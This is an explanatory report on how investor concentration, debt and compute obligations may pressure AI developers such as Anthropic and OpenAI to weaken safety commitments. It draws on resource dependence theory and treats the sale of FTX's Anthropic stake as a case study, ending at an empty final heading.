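# How funder instability and investor concentration affect safety commitments at AI developers

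## Who pays for AI development, and what have developers promised about safety?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek train large general-purpose AI models, which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The work requires more specialised chips, data centres and electricity than most companies can pay for from their own sales. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, it spent $9.7 billion in the same six months on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, on top of the $2.4 billion it cost to serve customers. Its signed future obligations are far larger. Investors, lenders and suppliers provide the rest of the money, and sometimes one company is all three.

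These developers have also made safety commitments, which are public or contractual promises to test, delay, restrict, staff or disclose something for the sake of safety. Keeping a commitment usually costs money, because tests use staff and computing time and delayed releases postpone revenue. A developer with steady profits can absorb that cost if it wants to, but one that needs outside funding for the next year has to consider how its funders will react.

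### Five kinds of commitment

Some commitments promise resources for safety work, but they rarely include a number. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. That same month the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies, and sixteen eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that signatories "commit generally to" advancing safety research and empowering their trust and safety teams. This wording doesn't specify how many people or chips the research should get.

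The White House signatories also promised to "red-team" their models before release, meaning that staff and outsiders would try to draw out dangerous behaviour, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They agreed to publish reports on what a model can do, where it fails and what the safety tests found.

Conditions for pausing appear mostly in frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' policies for handling catastrophic risks. The most definite of these policies contain an if-then rule. Once a model passes a stated threshold of dangerous capability, the company must have safeguards of a stated strength in place, or stop developing or deploying the model until it does. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which included rules like this. Anthropic scored highest with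 34%, Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria were strict because they came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to work out their procedures. But the finding about pauses does not depend on how strict the criteria were. Most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and left it unclear who would decide.

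Limits on who may direct the company are a different kind of promise. They determine who holds votes and board seats, and leave all decisions about the models to those people. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. However, the Foundation owned only 26% of the business after a restructuring in October 2025, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

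Both companies are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) quotes the purpose in the company's certificate of incorporation, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In practice, this legal form gives directors legal protection if they accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it does not require them to run any particular test or pause any work. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this balance. Some of them may not welcome the public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raised the possibility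 that investors would value the stock lower because of Anthropic's public benefit status.

### Which commitments bind

The White House commitments carry no penalties, and nobody set up a way to monitor them, so outsiders have little to go on except what companies publish. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A low score may mean that a company did not disclose work it had done, so the scores measure public evidence of compliance better than compliance itself.

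Frontier safety frameworks also began as voluntary documents, and a company can rewrite its own. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Two laws now give the frameworks some force. The European Union's AI Act lets developers of the most powerful models show compliance by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. The maximum fine equals roughly 15 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026. It was also unclear what counted as a violation when Stelling and colleagues wrote, and a framework full of phrases like "may consider" is hard to violate. Commitments on testing, disclosure and pausing therefore have partial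 legal backing, which depends on the wording the company chose or the EU's criteria require. No comparable statute backs promises of computing power for safety research.

Voting rights and board seats are more secure because a company writes them into its charter, and changing a Delaware charter ordinarily requires board approval and then a shareholder vote. This prevents a chief executive from acting alone, but it constrains shareholders less, and funders are often shareholders. A promise in a contract is also binding, as long as the other party is willing to enforce it.

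### What the money entitles its providers to

Shareholders own part of a company. They have no right to a fixed payment, only to a share of what remains after the company has paid everybody else, and they can usually vote on directors and major decisions. Votes don't always match the amount invested. In November 2026 Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public, and sold another $26.0 billion of stock privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). The private buyers paid the same $83 a share as the public but got non-voting stock. Anthropic's founders hold, through a company of their own, a single special share that has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business.

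All seven private buyers make chips, supply parts for them or sell computing power. A strategic investor is also a supplier, customer or competitor of the company it funds, and Google is all three to Anthropic.

Unlike a shareholder, a lender is owed a fixed sum with interest on fixed dates, whatever the company earns, and has no vote. But it can write conditions into the loan, and if the borrower misses a payment or breaks a condition, the lender can often demand the whole amount at once or seize assets. In a bankruptcy, lenders get their money before shareholders get any. Anthropic had $6.2 billion of debt when it went public and was unprofitable under standard accounting rules, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026).

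Some of the borrowing comes from suppliers. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes (written promises to repay) in place of quarterly rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the terms. The arrangement conserves Anthropic's cash now but leaves it with more debt later, because each quarter's interest is added to the principal instead of being paid in cash. At 9% a year, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion over five years. Notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period carry 13% interest, and the same amount would grow to about $1.90 billion.

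A convertible note is a loan that its holder can exchange for shares on agreed terms. The holder is owed repayment until it makes the exchange, and then shares in the company's growth as a shareholder instead. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic through such notes between 2023 and 2025. Amazon's notes convert into nonvoting preferred stock. Preferred stock typically ranks ahead of common stock for payment.

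Commitments to buy a minimum amount of computing power burden a developer much as debt does, although they bring in no money. The developer reserves capacity in a cloud company's data centres and promises to pay at least a set amount for it. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's minimums are $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, which it must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. Payment is not due until the supplier delivers. Anthropic's customers have made few such commitments to it, and Kahn points out that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

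A company's debt, leases and minimum purchases are fixed obligations, which it must pay whatever it earns. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations alone came to $900.9 billion in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), with $70.7 billion of that due in the twelve months from the end of September. At its first-half pace, the company's revenue for a full year would be less than half the $70.7 billion. Revenue was growing fast enough to put that comparison out of date within months, but meeting the obligations depends on the growth continuing.

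### How the main developers pay their way

OpenAI is in a similar position. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from NVIDIA and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Other investors brought the round to $122 billion, so those three companies provided about 90% of it. They paid in instalments, and NVIDIA and SoftBank had each just paid their last $10 billion in early October, according to the Chinese news report *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (IT之家, 2026). A month later, OpenAI had raised another $11 billion and had commitments of more than $665 billion for chips and data centres, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

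Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams sit inside companies that earn large profits from advertising. Their owners supplement those profits with outside money, and Axios reported in 2026 that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. xAI is harder to classify. Its owner, SpaceX, has a rocket and satellite business but also raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and discloses little about its finances.

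| Developer | Main sources of money, late 2026 | Lives on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Amazon, NVIDIA and SoftBank, which supplied about 90% of a $122bn round; a further $11bn in November | Outside money |
| Anthropic | $91.6bn from the public offering; $26.0bn from seven chip and computing companies; loans and supplier credit | Outside money |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent Alphabet, which owns Google | A parent's profits, with some outside money |
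| Meta | Its own advertising business | The company's own profits, with some borrowing |
| xAI | SpaceX, its owner | A parent that itself raises outside money |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind its founding | A parent's profits, at least in its early years |

The right-hand column can be used as a rough test of claims about funders. If Anthropic or OpenAI weakens a safety commitment in a year when it needs cash, the cause could be pressure from investors or competition with other developers. If Google and Meta, which don't need outside funding to survive, weaken theirs at about the same time, competition is the better guess. But a profitable parent company also makes commercial demands, and a comparison of only six companies can't establish much.

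Developers that depend on outside funding can face three kinds of trouble. The first is funder failure, when a main funder suddenly can't or won't keep paying because of bankruptcy, fraud or a political decision. OpenAI has some exposure to this through SoftBank, which has invested $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company. Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, describes a $10 billion SoftBank loan with safeguards tied to those same shares, so a fall in OpenAI's value would strain SoftBank just when OpenAI was most likely to need more money. The second is pressure from creditors, who can gain claims on a developer that has borrowed money or signed for more computing power than it can pay for. They can then press for payment ahead of spending that no contract protects, which includes most safety research. The third is dependence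 on a few large companies that hold much of the developer's stock and supply its chips. Even if no funder fails and every bill is paid, the developer knows it will have to go back to those companies for the next funding round.

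## How does needing someone's money give them influence?

A developer that must go back to the same few companies for its next funding round has a reason to keep them content. Sociologists call this resource dependence, meaning that outsiders gain influence over an organisation when it relies on them for something it cannot do without. Most of the theory comes from a 1962 paper and a 1978 book.

### Power as the other side's dependence

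The paper was Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). Richard Emerson, a sociologist at the University of Cincinnati, saw no point in calling someone powerful without saying over whom, since the same company can dominate its suppliers and take orders from its bank. So he treated power as a feature of a relationship. In his account, B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome if it tried, and it equals B's dependence:

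power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The equation doesn't produce numbers, because Emerson left open exactly how need and alternatives combine, but an example with money shows how it works. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion by the summer, and an investor offers it on condition that the developer halve the time it spends testing new models. If a second investor would supply the same sum on terms that cost $300 million more, the developer will refuse any demand from the first that it expects to cost more than $300 million, so that is roughly the limit of the first investor's power. Without a second investor, the limit is the harm the developer would suffer without the money, which might be bankruptcy.

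Power in this sense is a potential that becomes visible only when one party asks for something the other would rather refuse. If a developer's managers drop a costly test because they expect an investor to dislike it, the investor has influenced them without making a demand that anyone could discover. The influence also doesn't have to concern the thing supplied. Emerson's example was a person drawn into crime by someone he depends on for love and respect. By the same reasoning, a company that sells chips to a developer could influence how the developer tests its models.

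Dependence is usually mutual. *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review of the field by Davis and Cobb (2009), gives the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not easily get car bodies in volume from anyone else, and Fisher Body sold most of its output to General Motors, so each had power over the other. Emerson pointed out that equal powers don't cancel out, because both sides may still have to do things they would rather not.

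Emerson derived from his definition four ways for the weaker side, B, to change the relationship. B can want the thing less, find other sources, make A want more of what B offers, or cut off A's other sources. For an AI developer, that might mean growing more slowly, signing up more investors, becoming an investor's most valuable customer, or agreeing with other developers on minimum safety terms so that an investor can't take its money to a less careful one. Competition law might forbid such an agreement. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic deliberately looked for several sources of computing power and spread its needs over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others.

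The weaker side, B, can also leave the relationship as it is and revise its own values until A's demand no longer hurts. Emerson called this cost reduction, and he suspected that children do something similar when they adopt their parents' rules. This may be the most troublesome part of the theory for safety commitments. Managers who have come to believe that a test was never worth running will say so sincerely, and an outsider will struggle to tell them from managers who have learned something new about the test. B also still depends on A as much as before, so it remains exposed to A's next demand.

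### Criticality, discretion and concentration

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied Emerson's idea to organisations in their book *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They divided need into size, the share of an organisation's inputs or outputs that an exchange accounts for, and criticality, whether the organisation could keep running without that exchange. Electricity takes up little of an office's budget, but the office can't work without it. Advanced chips are both a large expense and a critical input for an AI developer. With money, timing matters more, because a funder who has yet to decide on next year's funding can withhold much more than one who has already paid in full.

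Pfeffer and Salancik also asked who has discretion over a resource, meaning a say in who gets it and how they use it. Owners have discretion, but so do people who control access to the resource or write the rules for its use. Funders keep more discretion when they pay in stages. Conditional funding is money that a funder pays, continues or increases only if the recipient meets a stated target or changes its structure. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contracts. A revenue target doesn't include safety requirements, but a developer that delays a release to finish safety tests may miss the target.

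The remaining factor is concentration, or how few suppliers control the resource. Having more suppliers helps only if the organisation can switch between them, so ten that act together as a cartel leave it no better off than one.

Even a heavily dependent organisation doesn't always give in. Pfeffer and Salancik listed ten conditions that make it likely to comply. These include that the organisation knows what the outsider wants and can do it, that the outsider can see whether it complied, and that the demand doesn't conflict with the demands of other important outsiders. Conflicting demands may protect some safety commitments. A developer that sells to hospitals and answers to regulators can tell an impatient investor that dropping a test would lose it customers or bring a fine. Promises about staff and computing power for safety research have less of this protection, because investors notice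 when a release is delayed but few customers would notice if a safety team shrank.

Hillman, Withers and Collins (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, another review with the same main title, organise the research around five responses that Pfeffer and Salancik thought open to a dependent organisation. It can:

- merge with the company it depends on;
- form a joint venture or alliance with it;
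- use its board of directors, for example by giving the other company a seat;
- turn to politics;
- replace its own executives.

Davis and Cobb sum up the theory's advice to managers as choosing the least constraining arrangement that still reduces uncertainty and dependence. Finding another supplier barely limits a company's freedom, an alliance limits it somewhat, a board seat more, and a merger most of all. As an example of using politics, they describe a large Michigan real estate company that faced an unwanted takeover and got the state legislature to pass a law preventing it.

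When a company depends on a funder, its response can increase the funder's influence. For example, it may offer the funder a board seat so that the funder will care about the company's survival, but the seat also gives the funder a vote on the company's decisions. The funder has then bought control rights, which are the formal power to elect directors, veto decisions or direct how a product is developed. Anthropic has tried to separate funding from control. According to Anthropic, its strategic partners hold non-voting stock that generally becomes voting stock only when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. This limits what the partners can do at a shareholder meeting, but they can still decline to invest again.

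Founders seem to know the risk. Davis and Cobb describe a 2008 study by Katila and colleagues, which found that young American technology companies tended to take money from large corporations when they badly needed money or managerial help, and when they had some defence against the corporation misusing what it learned from them. So the developers that accept strategic investors may be those best able to resist them, and their experience could make such investors look safer than they would be for a weaker company.

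### Imbalance and mutual dependence

*Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption* (Casciaro and Piskorski, 2005) separates two things that Pfeffer and Salancik both called interdependence. Power imbalance is the difference between the two sides' dependence on each other, and mutual dependence is the sum. Suppose we could score dependence from 0 to 10. If a developer is at 9 and an investor is at 1, the imbalance is 8 and the mutual dependence is 10. If both are at 5, the mutual dependence is still 10 but there is no imbalance. If both are at 9, there is still no imbalance, but the mutual dependence is 18 and each could ruin the other.

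Casciaro and Piskorski tested the distinction on mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely and power imbalance made them less likely. According to Davis and Cobb's summary, they explain that the more powerful company doesn't want to lose its advantage by merging with its dependants. The dependent companies that most want a merger may therefore have the least willing partners.

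Piskorski and Casciaro studied profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 and argued that, when two sides need each other a great deal, disputes over fairness reduce how much they trade. They argued that once the imbalance of power passes a certain point, the stronger side gets a larger share of a much smaller gain and ends up worse off than it would be trading with an equal. This would give an investor that also earns billions from a developer's computing contracts a reason not to press the developer too hard. It would not protect a small developer whose investor would hardly notice losing it.

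### How well the theory has done in tests

Davis and Cobb counted 3,334 citations of Pfeffer and Salancik's book by July 2008, but Pfeffer himself complained that the theory had become little more than a metaphor. Davis and Cobb thought this was partly because researchers had done too little to test and clarify its basic premises. Casciaro and Piskorski also called it an "appealing metaphor".

Many of the early tests also compared industries, although the theory is about organisations. Pfeffer and Salancik reported that competitors shared directors more often in more concentrated industries, yet American law has banned competitors from sharing directors since 1914. Davis and Cobb suspect that the industry categories were too broad. One category, chemicals, included drug companies, soap makers and paint manufacturers, which could share directors without being competitors.

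Drees and Heugens, in *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, answered part of the complaint by pooling 147 studies, seven of them unpublished. They asked whether more dependent organisations form more arrangements with others, and whether those arrangements are associated with more autonomy, legitimacy and profit. They estimated each link from the average correlations across the studies, controlling for an organisation's age, size and previous ties.

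| Arrangement | Link from dependence to the arrangement | Link from the arrangement to autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directors | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Alliances | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Joint ventures | 0.07 | none detected |
| Producing the resource in-house | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 0.09 | none detected |

A value of 0 means no relationship, and 0.08 means that a rise of one standard deviation in dependence goes with a rise of 0.08 standard deviations in the arrangement. Every link from dependence was in the direction the theory predicts, but Drees and Heugens called the overall effects small. Before these adjustments, the average correlation between dependence and an arrangement ranged from 0.08 for alliances to 0.17 for shared directors. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation between organisations. Other major theories of organisations do about as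 well.

The autonomy column is more relevant to safety. Autonomy here means a company's freedom to use its internal resources without regard to what its partners want, and a developer needs that freedom to keep paying for safety research that a partner thinks excessive. Alliances and shared directors were associated with more autonomy, while deals involving joint or full ownership were not. Looser ties might protect a company's independence, or independent companies might prefer looser ties, and the correlations don't show which came first.

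Power imbalance and mutual dependence each had an average correlation of 0.10 with forming arrangements. This is hard to reconcile with Casciaro and Piskorski's finding that the two have opposite effects, although that finding covers only mergers and the 0.10 covers all five arrangements.

Drees and Heugens tested whether dependent organisations make deals, so none of these figures measures whether those organisations then did what their funders asked. The claim that matters most for safety commitments, that dependent organisations comply, has to rest on other evidence.

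### Measuring funding concentration

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated an organisation's funding is. It is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total, so an organisation with one funder scores 1 and one with ten equal funders scores 0.10. Squaring gives large funders extra weight. A funder with a 50% share adds 0.25 to the index, while five funders with 10% each add a total of 0.05.

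Anthropic's index has fallen a long way. By spring 2022 the company had announced two funding rounds, of $124 million and $580 million. About $500 million of the $704 million total came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt later that year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Share of total | Added to the index |
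|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | FTX | about $0.5bn | 71% | 0.50 |
| October 2026 | Amazon | about $18bn | 13% | 0.016 |
| October 2026 | Google | about $23bn | 16% | 0.027 |

The other funders in 2022 could have added at most 0.08 to the index, even if all their money had come from one source, so the full index was between 0.50 and 0.59. In October 2026 Amazon and Google together added about 0.04. If no other funder had put in more than Amazon, the full index was at most about 0.13. Dividing one by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same score, so Anthropic went from the equivalent of at most two equal funders to at least seven.

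The figure for Amazon is more reliable than the one for Google. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) takes Amazon's $18 billion from Amazon's own accounts, which list $8 billion of convertible notes and two $5 billion purchases of preferred stock. But those accounts stop at the end of June, and Amazon could have paid more by October. If either company's figure were $10 billion too low, the two companies would together add about 0.07, still far below FTX's 0.50.

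In November, new investors in the public offering reduced both companies' shares of the money. Google put in another $10 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), but adding the offering and the private sale to the total still lowers the two companies' contribution to about 0.02.

Amazon's and Google's ownership is more concentrated than their funding. Technopolis News puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%, and Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8% by converting the rest of its notes. Amazon's early money bought far more stock per dollar because some of its notes convert at about $2.09 a share, roughly one-fortieth of the $83 offering price. With these stakes, the two companies would score 0.04 on an index of ownership, or about 0.07 if Amazon converted everything.

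### What the index leaves out

The index covers only money a company has already received, while Emerson's definition depends on what an organisation needs next and where else it could get it. The index can therefore overstate the risk to a company with one past funder and many willing new ones, and understate the risk to a company with twenty past funders, none of whom will pay again. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, so it didn't urgently need any particular investor.

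Anthropic did need chips and data centres, and money is only a partial substitute for them. A dollar from one investor is as good as a dollar from another, but a developer that loses a computing supplier has to find free capacity elsewhere and may have to adapt its software to different chips. Contracts with many suppliers don't remove the problem, because contracted capacity may not yet have power and permits. The Morningstar analyst makes this distinction about Anthropic's capacity.

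Sean listed the minimum payments that Anthropic has promised to three cloud companies for computing power. Google would receive 44% of the total, Amazon 40% and Microsoft 16%. Applying the same formula to these shares gives an index of 0.38, roughly three times the highest plausible figure for Anthropic's funding in October. Anthropic also gets computing power from other companies, so an index that covered all its suppliers could be much lower.

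Anthropic has also come to rely more on cloud companies to reach its customers, even as its funding has become less concentrated. Customers who bought through cloud companies' online marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes.

Separate indexes for money, chips and sales would still miss the overlap between them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, points out that Amazon and Google also rent Anthropic its chips, resell its models and sell AI of their own. A dispute over one of these relationships could spread to the others. But Amazon and Google would have a lot to lose from a serious dispute, since their stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the offering price. In Casciaro and Piskorski's terms, the mutual dependence is very high, and the imbalance is hard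 to judge from outside.

### Predictions and a rival explanation

If the theory holds for AI developers, losing a main funder would hurt most when nobody can replace it quickly. The developer would then cut whatever isn't protected by a contract, or accept harsher terms from a new funder. Companies short of cash would take more safety risks, and give up more control to larger partners, than they would with plenty of cash. Investors without votes would still win concessions if they controlled something scarce. Nonprofits that have lost their main donor offer a comparison, including evidence on whether having several sources of income helps.

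The pressure should also be strongest where the funder's own interests are at stake. A car maker that advertises in a newspaper has reason to want gentle coverage of faults in its cars, but much less reason to care how the paper covers a chemical spill. If the same holds in AI, safety promises that delay revenue would weaken around funding rounds, and would weaken more at OpenAI and Anthropic than at Google or Meta. Dependence can also help safety, because a funder who cared a great deal about testing could use the same leverage to demand more of it.

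The rival explanation is that developers' safety decisions depend mainly on what their founders believe or what their competitors do. Anthropic is a good example. Mowshowitz expects its founders, who hold a narrow majority of votes, to run the company more or less indefinitely. He also reads the company's filing as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does. In his reading, the filing also claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Managers who think this way could weaken a safety promise even if they had no investors. Competition and belief look like better explanations than a shortage of cash for Anthropic's decisions in late 2026. The argument is weaker over several years, because Anthropic has signed contracts that its cash on hand will not cover.

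The explanations are also hard to separate. Competition makes developers buy more chips, which makes them more dependent on whoever pays for the chips. Founders' beliefs may shift through Emerson's cost reduction, but investors may also choose founders who already agree with them, in which case neither has influenced the other. Timing can help. If a developer weakened a promise just before a funding round, when its rivals had done nothing new, that would be evidence for the influence of money. It would be evidence against that influence if a developer kept an expensive promise while its main investor was openly asking it to stop.

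## What happened to Anthropic when FTX collapsed?

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that supplied about 71% of the money in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. This is the clearest case of an AI developer's main funder failing, and court records show in detail what happened to FTX's shares in Anthropic.

### A large stake without votes

Many news reports date FTX's investment to 2021, but prosecutors at the trial of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave April 2022, according to Cryptonewz's *Prosecutors Seek to Block SBF from Presenting Current Value of FTX's Anthropic*. The contract for the later sale of the shares, Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), lists an investment agreement dated 5 October 2021 and amended on 4 March and 27 April 2022. The agreement was a variant of a SAFE, in which an investor pays for shares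 that the company will issue later, usually at its next funding round. FTX therefore agreed to invest in 2021, but the deal was not final until spring 2022, which is probably also when FTX paid the $500 million.

Clifton Bay was the new name of an investment company owned by Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Peter Easton, an accounting expert who testified at the trial, traced the $500 million through Alameda's bank accounts to FTX customers' deposits.

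Anthropic was valued at $3.4 billion when FTX invested, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). At that price, $500 million would have bought 13% to 15% of the company, depending on whether the valuation included the new money. The Block reported that the stake was 7.84% by February 2024, presumably because Anthropic had issued more shares to other investors. The shares had no voting rights, according to Ligon's *Bankers Are Lining Up Buyers for FTX’s 8% Stake in AI Startup* (2024), so FTX had provided most of Anthropic's early money without gaining a vote on its directors.

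### What the estate could decide

After FTX went bankrupt, its shares in Anthropic belonged to an estate whose managers had to raise money for creditors. Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for the estate, told the court that it was "selling everything and putting the money in the bank", according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*. The sale contract let the estate pursue whichever deal it thought would raise the most. Until the court approved the sale, the estate could cut one buyer's allocation to sell shares to another at a higher price, regardless of whether either buyer cared about AI safety.

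The estate could choose when to sell the shares, at what price, and whether by auction or private negotiation, but it could sell only the rights FTX had owned. The court's order would free the shares from creditors' claims, while the transfer restrictions in Anthropic's shareholder agreements stayed in force. Every buyer had to accept those agreements as if it were an original party. One of them covered first refusal, which normally lets a company or its existing investors match an outsider's offer. The transfer documents also provided for Anthropic's consent.

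Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei took little part in the sale of FTX's stake but could vet potential investors, and, citing national security, they told the bankers not to sell to Saudi Arabia, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*. They didn't exclude Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The American committee that reviews foreign investments could also have intervened.

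The creditors gained no say over safety at Anthropic because their claims were against FTX. Those claims were also for fixed sums, since Judge John Dorsey valued each one at what FTX had owed on the day it filed for bankruptcy (Fortune, 2024). Creditors therefore cared about the sale price of FTX's Anthropic shares and had little reason to care how Anthropic behaved after the sale.

Some customers objected to the sale. Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte (2024), in *Limited Objection*, argued that FTX had bought the shares with stolen deposits, so the shares belonged to the customers and the estate had no right to sell them. They also opposed private sales without notice, and wanted to be able to bid using the money FTX owed them. None of their requests concerned how Anthropic trained or tested its models, and they said they did not want to block a deal that would maximise the estate's value.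 The two sides settled by adding wording about creditors' rights to the court's order. Winning the shares would not have given the customers a vote at Anthropic, because the stock was non-voting.

### The sale

An attempt to sell FTX's Anthropic shares in June 2023 failed after months of stalled checks by potential buyers. On 3 February 2024, FTX's estate asked the court for permission to sell them. Judge Dorsey approved the plan at a hearing on 22 February, and the formal order followed a week later. On 22 March the estate agreed to sell 29.5 million shares, about two-thirds of its stake, to 24 buyers for $884 million.

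Each of the 24 investors paid $30.0045 a share. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment Company, spent $500 million. Mubadala wholly owns ATIC, according to CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024). Jane Street, a trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, spent $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity spent $45 million. The Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which all have social missions, together bought less than 1% of the block.

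The estate sold the rest for $452.2 million, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale*, which dates the court filing to 31 May. The headline's $800 million is too low, since the March sale alone was worth more. Together the two sales came to about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid. ATIC, the largest buyer, got roughly 3% of Anthropic, a much smaller stake than FTX had started with.

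The FTX estate sold 7.84% of Anthropic for $1.34 billion, which values the whole company at about $17 billion. That is only 7% below the $18.4 billion valuation CryptoSlate gives for the time, a small discount for non-voting shares from a seller that had to raise cash. Other FTX assets did much worse. CoinDesk reports that the estate got $50 million for LedgerX, a trading platform that FTX's American arm had bought for about $298 million in 2021. If investors had lost interest in AI, the estate might have sold its Anthropic shares just as cheaply, and a low price would have made it harder for Anthropic to raise money. Instead, the sale may have introduced Anthropic to future funders. GIC (2026), which co-led Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, lists Jane Street and Fidelity among the round's investors.

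### New money and new promises

Anthropic found other investors before the sale. Google invested $300 million, compared with FTX's $500 million (Fortune, 2023). Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, led a $450 million round in May 2023. Investors in that round and later ones gained the right to elect a director, which FTX had never had. In September, Amazon promised $1.25 billion immediately and up to $2.75 billion later, according to *Why Anthropic's Founder Left Sam Altman’s OpenAI*.

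Anthropic made its best-known safety commitments in the same months. It joined the White House commitments in July, and in September it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy was a frontier safety framework with if-then rules for pausing training or delaying a release. Dario Amodei said in an interview with Fortune (2025) that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy.

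| Date | Money | Safety commitments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | FTX's side signs the $500m investment agreement | |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic announces the $580m round that includes FTX's money | |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy | |
| By February 2023 | Google invests $300m | |
| May 2023 | Spark Capital leads a $450m round | |
| July 2023 | | Anthropic joins the White House commitments |
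| 19 September 2023 | | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy and announces its trust |
| 25 September 2023 | Amazon announces an investment of up to $4bn | |
| October 2023 | Google agrees to invest up to $2bn more | |
| March 2024 | Amazon completes its $4bn; FTX's estate agrees to sell its first block of shares | |
| May 2024 | FTX's estate agrees to sell the rest | |

Anthropic's conduct in 2023 suggests that dependence on funders does not always weaken safety promises. The company had lost its largest funder, FTX, and was looking for far more money than FTX had given it. It still made its most detailed promises up to that point, six days before announcing the Amazon deal.

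However, these promises placed few constraints on Anthropic at the time. The company judged its models to be below the level that would trigger the stricter safeguards, so the policy did not require it to stop training or hold back a product. Anthropic may also have wanted its rules and its trust in place before a large investor arrived, in which case it may have made the promises sooner because it expected the money. The dates are equally consistent with funding having made no difference.

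### Did the collapse change anything?

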